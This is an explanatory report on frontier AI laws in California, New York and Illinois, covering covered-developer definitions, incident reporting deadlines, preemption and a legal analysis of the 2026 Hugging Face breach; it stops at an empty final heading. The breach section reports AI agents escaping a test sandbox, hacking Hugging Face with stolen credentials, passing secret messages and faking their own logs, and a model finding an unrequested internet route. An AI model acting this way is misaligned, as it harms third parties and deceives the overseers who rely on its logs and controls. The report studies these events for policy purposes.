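# Whistleblower protections, incident reporting and false-statement penalties in frontier AI laws

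## Which laws are these, and whom do they cover?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first American one in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader regulation, also covers these companies.

The laws respond to a gap in knowledge between AI companies and officials. A company can test a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and its engineers know which results worried them, while officials mostly know what the company chooses to publish. California's legislators made this complaint in the findings that open Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. They wrote that the major developers already published safety documents voluntarily,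 but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

These laws use three tools to narrow the gap between what companies know about their models' risks and what outsiders know. Incident reporting rules require a company to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong with a model. Whistleblower protections forbid a company to silence or punish employees who report dangers or violations. False-statement penalties let the state fine a company that misleads people about its models' risks or how it manages them.

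### From a veto to three state laws

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, was stricter. Introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, it would have required frontier companies to assess whether their models could kill people on a large scale or disable infrastructure the public relies on. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024.

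Newsom also convened a working group of AI experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The group based its principles on an ethos it called "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should put this into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise. The state then requires them to disclose the evidence behind their practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Regulating early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. The approach is meant to address this dilemma with a law that mainly generates evidence, so that lawmakers can write a better one later.

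Wiener rebuilt SB 53, a bill he already had before the Legislature, around this idea, as he announced in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law dropped the compulsory audits and the kill switch. It kept a duty to publish safety plans and follow them, a duty to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), protection for some employees, and a ban on misleading statements.

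Debate over whether the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake resumed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and state officials said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. His claim can't be tested because the bill never took effect, and he was running for Congress when he made it. A former OpenAI employee made the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by very roughly two years. That seems plausible for audits at least, since California still does not require them. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level.

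Assemblyman Alex Bores wrote New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as following one template, with definitions and thresholds that match closely now that New York has amended its act.

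Summaries of the Illinois law have differed over which duties start in 2027 and which in 2028. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, settles it. The act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that date governs incident reports, transparency reports, whistleblower protection and the ban on false statements. Two duties, both of which fall only on the largest developers, wait until 1 January 2028: writing and following a published safety framework, and hiring an independent auditor every year. (A company that first qualifies as a large developer later than that has 90 days before the audit duty begins.)

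From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under their safety frameworks, but it will not require the frameworks themselves until a year later. This gap may not matter much in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

More states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and finds that the state bills share their core priorities with approaches abroad. The main example abroad is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", but it belongs to a different legal tradition and uses different definitions.

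### What the shared terms mean

The American laws cover a company only if it meets every one of a short series of linked definitions. The wording here is California's, which Illinois repeats almost word for word.

A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Without that rule, a company could avoid the law by training a base model just under the threshold and doing the rest of the work as later modifications. The wording leaves unclear whether a company that modifies another company's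 model must count the first company's computing towards its own total.

A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has started to train one. A developer that has begun a training run and intends it to exceed 10^26 operations is covered even before the model is finished.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a conglomerate must count the conglomerate's revenue. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a frontier developer that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing is not a large one.

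Under SB 53, every frontier developer in California must report critical safety incidents (four kinds of event that the statute lists), publish basic facts about each new model, and refrain from retaliating against covered employees. Only large frontier developers must also write a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The fines also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would be breaking the law but could not be fined under SB 53's penalty section.

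*Catastrophic risk* is the idea that the rest of the law serves. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage or use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
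2. act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so a stock market loss alone is not a catastrophe under the statute.

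This definition is narrower than the everyday phrase suggests. The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates, such as the harm from a model that helps with ten thousand small frauds. The second pathway requires the absence of meaningful human oversight, so on its face it excludes a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, however bad the damage. The definition covers human misuse mainly through the weapons pathway. These limits also affect the duty to report, the protection of employees and the ban on false statements, which all use the term.

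The last shared term is the *frontier AI framework*, the documented technical and organisational protocols a developer uses to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law leaves the substance to the developer, which decides for itself what level of risk is too high but must publish its framework and comply with it. The weakness of this approach is that a developer can make compliance easy by promising little.

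### Why nobody outside can be sure who is covered

Revenue is the easier of the two tests to apply. OpenAI and Google, for example, clearly took in more than $500 million last year. Computing power is harder to check because developers seldom publish how many operations they used to train a model. SB 53 does not require them to disclose that number, even though it decides whether the law applies at all. The transparency report that must accompany each new model has to give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

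Each company applies the test to itself, using figures that only it holds. An outsider can estimate the training computation of a well-known model and be fairly confident that it is over the threshold. Estimates are not much help for a model near the threshold or one that a company uses only internally.

The Legislature seems to have recognised this difficulty. Under the text in AGORA, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It must favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify and that let a company determine before training whether the law will apply to it. It must also consider whether the definitions still capture the most advanced models. A fixed number of operations will eventually fail to do so, because better methods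 let developers reach a given capability with less computing. The Legislature also acknowledged in its findings that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks. The department can only recommend changes to the thresholds, which take a new statute to enact.

When it is unclear whom a law covers, it is also hard to tell who is complying with it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, held a hearing on the OpenAI breach on 10 August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said, as Mission Local reported. Her remark is evidence of what a well-placed legislator could find out, not evidence that companies were breaking the law. The incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use that companies owe the state are exempt from California's public records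 law, so a company could be sending OES everything it should without the public or most legislators knowing.

In December 2026 it is still not much clearer which companies such laws should cover. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed that question among the choices California faces as it begins implementation. Their group has unusual access to the subject (one writer now works at OES and another at Anthropic), so it is more telling that they treat the question as open.

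The Department of Technology must submit its review to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. From that date, OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on reports from employees. Both will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so they will not name the companies covered, though they may show whether anyone has reported anything.

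From 1 January 2027, Illinois will bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement giving its business names, offices and, if it is privately held, its main owners. The state's emergency management agency will publish a list of the developers that have filed, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The list should let the public see for the first time which companies accept that they are large frontier developers, but it won't show whether a missing company falls outside the definition or has failed to file as required.

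California may also change its law before these reports have provided much information. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them. Nine days later he ordered an expert group to recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The recommendations were published on 18 November. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. They are proposals for legislation and have not yet changed the law.

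### What could displace the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. Opponents of state AI laws have been trying for more than a year to get them preempted, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow the industry down. Supporters reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace the state laws.

The first big attempt to block state AI laws came in the summer of 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing them for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill with 99 votes, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Alan Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that has opposed every such effort, but the vote is a matter of record.

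President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. Because an executive order only directs federal agencies, it cannot repeal a state statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override state AI laws. Its framework proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). SB 53 fits that description fairly well. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argued that existing federal law already overrides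 some state AI rules.

A year later, none of this has removed a frontier AI law. At the end of November, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) still treated it as an open question whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted. The pressure may have had some effect in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI act, not a frontier AI law, with a weaker one in May 2026 while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending.

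Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws because it can override them, which the president cannot do alone. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. In exchange, it offered federal rules similar to the states' own. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the same $500 million threshold, much the same definition of catastrophic risk, and audits every six months. The two representatives later split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's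 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

According to Broadband Breakfast, its preemption clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The list does not include whistleblower protection. If Congress passed the clause in that form, a state might lose its requirements for incident reports and published frameworks but keep its rules on retaliation. Those rules would then protect employees who reported violations of state duties that no longer existed.

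That form now looks unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her proposal is a form of "floor" preemption, in which Congress sets a minimum that states may exceed. Someone would have to decide whether a state law with faster deadlines but narrower definitions is stronger or weaker than the federal version. The president can also veto a bill that leaves strict state laws standing, and the new Democratic majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. On 2 December the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith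 (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

At the end of September 2026, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach in which the industry would mostly regulate itself, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Self-regulation does not preempt state laws, but it matters politically because opponents of those laws can cite it as an alternative.

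SB 53 contains three provisions that defer to federal authority. One says the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true anyway. Another lets OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, provided the federal standard is at least equivalent. A company that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports. Illinois will accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

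The third opening has had less attention and may matter sooner. If a frontier developer has a contract with a federal body and SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with its terms, the conflicting part of the act gives way. Such a contract needs no vote in Congress or approval by a court. A secrecy term in a defence agreement might, for instance, stop a developer from describing to OES an incident that involved a model built for the military. The word "strictly" suggests that the exception applies only when the company cannot obey both the contract and the statute, but the act does not define it. The contract may well be secret too.

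## What must a company report under the American state laws, and how fast?

California requires frontier developers of any size to tell state officials about every *critical safety incident* involving one of their frontier models, and New York and Illinois will require the same from January 2027. The legal definition of the term excludes many events that an engineer would call serious.

### The four kinds of incident

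SB 53, in the text that AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of event:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

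(Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.)

The Illinois General Assembly copied this list almost word for word. New York's list has the same four kinds, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the law.

A company must report a theft, a catastrophe or a loss of control only once it has caused harm. Deception is the one kind of incident that a company must report even if nobody has been harmed, but strict conditions apply, which the next section examines. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the law as covering only deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which is a fair description except that it omits deception.

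The amount of harm required also varies. For theft and loss of control, any bodily injury is enough, even a minor one. The threshold for the catastrophe category is less clear. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so the natural reading is that it "materialises" only when harm on that scale occurs. But the statute could also be read to cover a smaller disaster of the same type, such as a failed attack with a model-designed pathogen that killed three people. Companies will presumably prefer the natural reading. Under that reading, if an autonomous model carried out a cyberattack that cost hospitals $900 million but injured nobody, its developer would have to report the attack only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes.

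SB 53 has a second, wider definition that applies only to its whistleblower chapter. Under that definition, a theft of weights from any foundation model, not just a frontier model, counts if it leads to "damage to, or loss of, property". The wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects but doesn't add to what the company must report.

New York's law may define catastrophic risk slightly differently. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley published on Mondaq, describes the third pathway as a model that evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the final text reads that way, the definition is partly circular.

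A danger that has not yet caused harm usually falls outside the duty to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 does not require companies to tell OES about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If a large developer finds in testing that its new model gives expert help with nerve agents, it must deal with the finding under its safety framework and summarise its assessment when it releases the model, but it has no incident to report.

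California may widen its definition of a reportable incident. In a September 2026 executive order, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The resulting November recommendations would "expand safety incident reporting", according to the governor's announcement, which ran in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The announcement does not specify a new threshold.

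### What starts the clock

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but does not define "discovering". Companies tend to learn about incidents in pieces. Security staff may notice a strange login on Monday, confirm on Thursday that someone has copied the model weights, and hear a month later that the thief has hurt somebody. Because the injury is part of the definition of a critical safety incident, the company could reasonably argue that it had discovered only a theft until then. A less scrupulous company could delay discovery by investigating slowly.

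New York's wording leaves less room for delay. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That period runs from a determination that one has occurred, or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger is meant to stop a company from waiting until it is certain.

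The "or" in New York's rule makes it slightly unclear when the 72 hours begin. A company that had good grounds for belief on Monday but reached a formal determination on Friday could claim that its 72 hours began on Friday. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would make the reasonable-belief wording almost pointless. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation. Illinois avoids the question, because its 72 hours run only from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief.

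Short deadlines let officials act while an incident is still going on, but they also require companies to report before they know what happened. Fifteen days should be enough for a company to work out the basics, but by then it may be too late for the state to do much more than record the incident.

California's November recommendations would cut its deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would be the shortest of the three deadlines, but if it ran from "discovery", companies could still report later than under a 72-hour deadline that ran from reasonable belief. Lawmakers could not introduce a bill to make the change until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

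### What the report contains and who receives it

California's reports go to OES. New York's go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, the developer must report both to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General, who is the only official there who can sue over a failure to report. In California and New York, the receiving office decides whether to pass the report on to the enforcer, although New York's office must at least consider doing so.

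The report itself is short. Each act requires the state to set up a reporting channel that asks for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

In Illinois, the form must include the question about internal use, but answering it may be optional because the act omits it from the list of what a developer's own disclosure must include. None of the acts expressly requires a company to report the cause, the number of people hurt or the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat, though a sensible company would include some of this in its statement.

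In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report, but the reporting rules do not require it to. This is a weakness where the deadline is 72 hours, because the developer has to file when it knows least.

Only developers must report incidents. These rules do not require a hospital or bank that uses a frontier model to report an injury the model causes, and the developer may never hear of it. The acts partly make up for this by letting the public report incidents. The state offices must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. California and Illinois also encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

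### When someone is in imminent danger

Under a separate rule in all three states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident may be about to kill or seriously injure someone. The right authority depends on the incident and may be the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. If a model were helping someone poison a reservoir, for example, the developer would need to contact people who could get there.

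In New York, this warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to DIGIT's official page as described in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). California's act makes its 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which leaves some room to argue that one notice is enough, though a cautious company would send both.

The 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of model weights or a loss of control does not become one until somebody has been hurt. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced that they would use them against a hospital's life-support systems tomorrow, the danger would be imminent, but the rule would not apply to the theft because nobody had been injured yet. Deception is the only category of incident that clearly can trigger the rule before anyone is harmed.

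The three states compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
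| Recipient of the ordinary report | OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Amended report | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets, perhaps with the agency's agreement |
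| First yearly report by the state | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

### An example with stolen weights

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has stolen the weights of one of its frontier models. If nobody has been hurt, the theft category does not apply, regardless of how valuable the weights are or who has them.

If one person is injured as a result, and the developer learns of it the same day, the report is due by 4 March in New York and Illinois and by 16 March in California. If the developer also learns that more people are in imminent danger, it must tell an appropriate authority by 2 March.

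In practice the injury would probably come later, because a thief needs time to put a model to use. If the developer learns on 1 June that someone has used the stolen model in an attack that injured a technician, it must report by 4 June in New York and Illinois and by 16 June in California. Officials might then first hear of the theft through this channel more than three months after the company did. They might also never hear of it, because a stolen model runs on the thief's computers, where the developer can't see what it does, so the developer may not be able to connect an injury with the theft.

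### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. One such risk is that a model will get around the company's own oversight. The public transparency report is due only when the developer makes a model available to a third party, so these summaries cover the earlier period, when the company may already be using the model internally.

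By default, companies must submit a summary every three months. In California, a company can instead specify "another reasonable schedule" and inform OES in writing. OES does not have to approve the schedule, so a company could arguably choose to report once a year. In New York, the state's office must agree to any alternative. In Illinois, the relevant sentence ends with "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", and it is unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule or only to written updates about it.

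Guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services makes the summaries due within 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review. A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would therefore be due by 30 April.

The main weakness of this rule is the phrase "any assessment", which means developers must summarise only the assessments that exist. None of the acts specifies what a summary must contain. A developer that examines its internal risks often and candidly will therefore have more to report than one that seldom does. California limits this problem somewhat, because a large developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and the developer must follow that framework.

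Even so, the summaries are probably the better source of early warning. A summary can describe a developer's worries about a model before the model has done any damage, whereas an incident report usually comes after someone has been hurt.

### What happens to the reports afterwards

SB 53 does not require OES to take any particular action after reviewing a report, such as investigating, replying to the company or warning other developers that the same thing could happen to them. The Institute for Law & AI describes the consequences of these reports as unclear.

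According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the November recommendations would let state officials order a model halted when there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The state cannot currently issue such orders. After each one, OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

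All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records law. The California Legislature explained in its act that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a sensible reason to keep a report secret while a security hole remains open, but it is less convincing years later, and the exemption has no end date.

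Under SB 53, OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule, while New York allows its office to consider those risks but does not require it to. CalMatters (2025) reported before SB 53 took effect that incident reports would go to legislators and the governor, perhaps with redactions for trade secrets, but the act does not require officials to send them.

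New York's office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, while the sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries. Both of those states also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A California legislator might therefore have no clear way to find out what companies have told OES about the models they run internally.

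From January 2027, OES must send legislators and the governor an anonymised report each year. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity may be difficult to preserve because there are so few large developers. If OES had reviewed only one incident, for instance, almost any detail could identify the company, so the safest report would give little more than the number of incidents.

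New York and Illinois start their yearly reports later. Their reports must also cover other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law that it recommends. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes New York's report as public.

### Reporting under a federal rule instead

A developer can follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's only after the state has designated that federal law, regulation or guidance document. The developer then declares that it intends to follow the federal rule. It then counts as complying with state law to the extent that it meets the federal standard, until it withdraws the declaration or the state withdraws the designation.

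The federal rule does not need to require any report to the state, so California could approve an arrangement under which a company reported an incident to the federal government but not to OES. New York guards against this by requiring the developer to send copies to the state at the same time as the originals.

The scope of the substitution also varies. In California and New York it covers incident reporting, so a large developer would apparently still owe the state its internal-use summaries. Illinois's provision is much broader. It treats a developer as complying with the whole act to the extent that the developer meets the designated federal standard, which may be why Illinois also insists on a federal audit requirement.

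This option is mostly theoretical for now because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The states can use a federal guidance document instead of a law, so a federal agency could in principle supply a suitable standard.

### What the states have built so far

OES has opened a secure online portal through its Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to its page titled with SB 53's formal name, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Companies use the portal to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and members of the public can report incidents there.

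New York is still staffing DIGIT, its AI oversight office. On 21 September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to WRFA, Department of Financial Services staff who know cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state planned to add more full-time staff in the following weeks and months.

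DIGIT's portal opened on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A new research centre at Binghamton University, funded with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A three-day deadline is more useful if the people who receive the report can understand it, so this help matters about as much as the wording of the statute.

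OES's page gives no count of the reports California has received, and the office does not appear to have published one elsewhere. The state's register of agency reports lists the first yearly summary as due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York and Illinois have no compulsory reports yet because their reporting duties begin on the same day.

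## Why did the state reporting rules miss the 2026 Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. California's reporting rules had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that the rules did not apply.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Without being told to, the agents (models working through a task on their own) got out of that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them with the test.

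The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. The public learned about the breach from the two companies. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so they would have gone to OES but not to the public.

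### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The breach injured nobody and apparently cost far less than $1 billion, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth, deception, requires deceptive techniques against the developer, subversion of its controls or monitoring, conduct outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and materially increased catastrophic risk. The company has to report the breach only if all four elements are present.

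Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this test within days of OpenAI's announcement. They thought the breach might meet some of the elements but doubted that it met them all. They lacked the facts to judge whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions to obtain answers they weren't supposed to have, which looks like cheating, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

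Evidence that agents had hidden their activity emerged in late August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. Faked logs mislead the OpenAI staff who rely on them. That seems enough to meet the first element, unless "deceptive" requires an intention that nobody can prove a model has. The statute refers to deceptive "techniques", which suggests that conduct matters more than state of mind.

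The second element is hard to meet because the deception must serve to subvert the controls or monitoring. Agents that escape through a software flaw defeat a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. The agents also used stolen credentials, but that deceived Hugging Face, and the statute counts only deception of the developer. The faked logs are better evidence, since a developer uses logs to monitor its models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports, citing OpenAI's technical report, that agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read credentials belonging to a security monitoring tool, but this doesn't by itself show that they interfered with the tool.

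### Does the exclusion for evaluations apply?

SB 53's exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena also thought the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion because, as far as they knew, the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company.

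An earlier incident at Anthropic shows where the exclusion might apply. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then worked out a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. If the exclusion covered everything a model does during a test, developers would never have to report deception during testing, which is when they are most likely to run an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

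### Did the breach demonstrate greater catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. They argued that the ability to hack autonomously makes the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but that most improvements in AI do the same. The breach did not come close to causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

The case for reporting is somewhat stronger than they allowed. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both are routes to catastrophe under the statute, though this incident was much smaller. The statute requires that the incident demonstrated an increased risk, not that it caused great harm. If great harm were necessary, the deception category would add very little to the others.

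OpenAI's own description also suggests that the risk had increased. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). After saying this publicly, it would be awkward for OpenAI to tell a regulator that the risk was no greater than before.

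But the law doesn't set a baseline for "increased" or a threshold for "materially". OpenAI could reply that it was testing its models in isolation because it already knew they were dangerously good at hacking, and that the breach therefore revealed a badly built test environment rather than a new risk.

The evidence available since August suggests that the first three elements are probably met, but whether the fourth is met remains open. Arnold and Llerena's more general objection still holds. Before a company knows whether it must report, it has to establish whether its model engaged in deception and what that implies about catastrophic risk. Officials need an incident report to start answering those same questions. The evidence of faked logs became public more than a month after the breach, and only because OpenAI let outsiders look.

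### OES's answer

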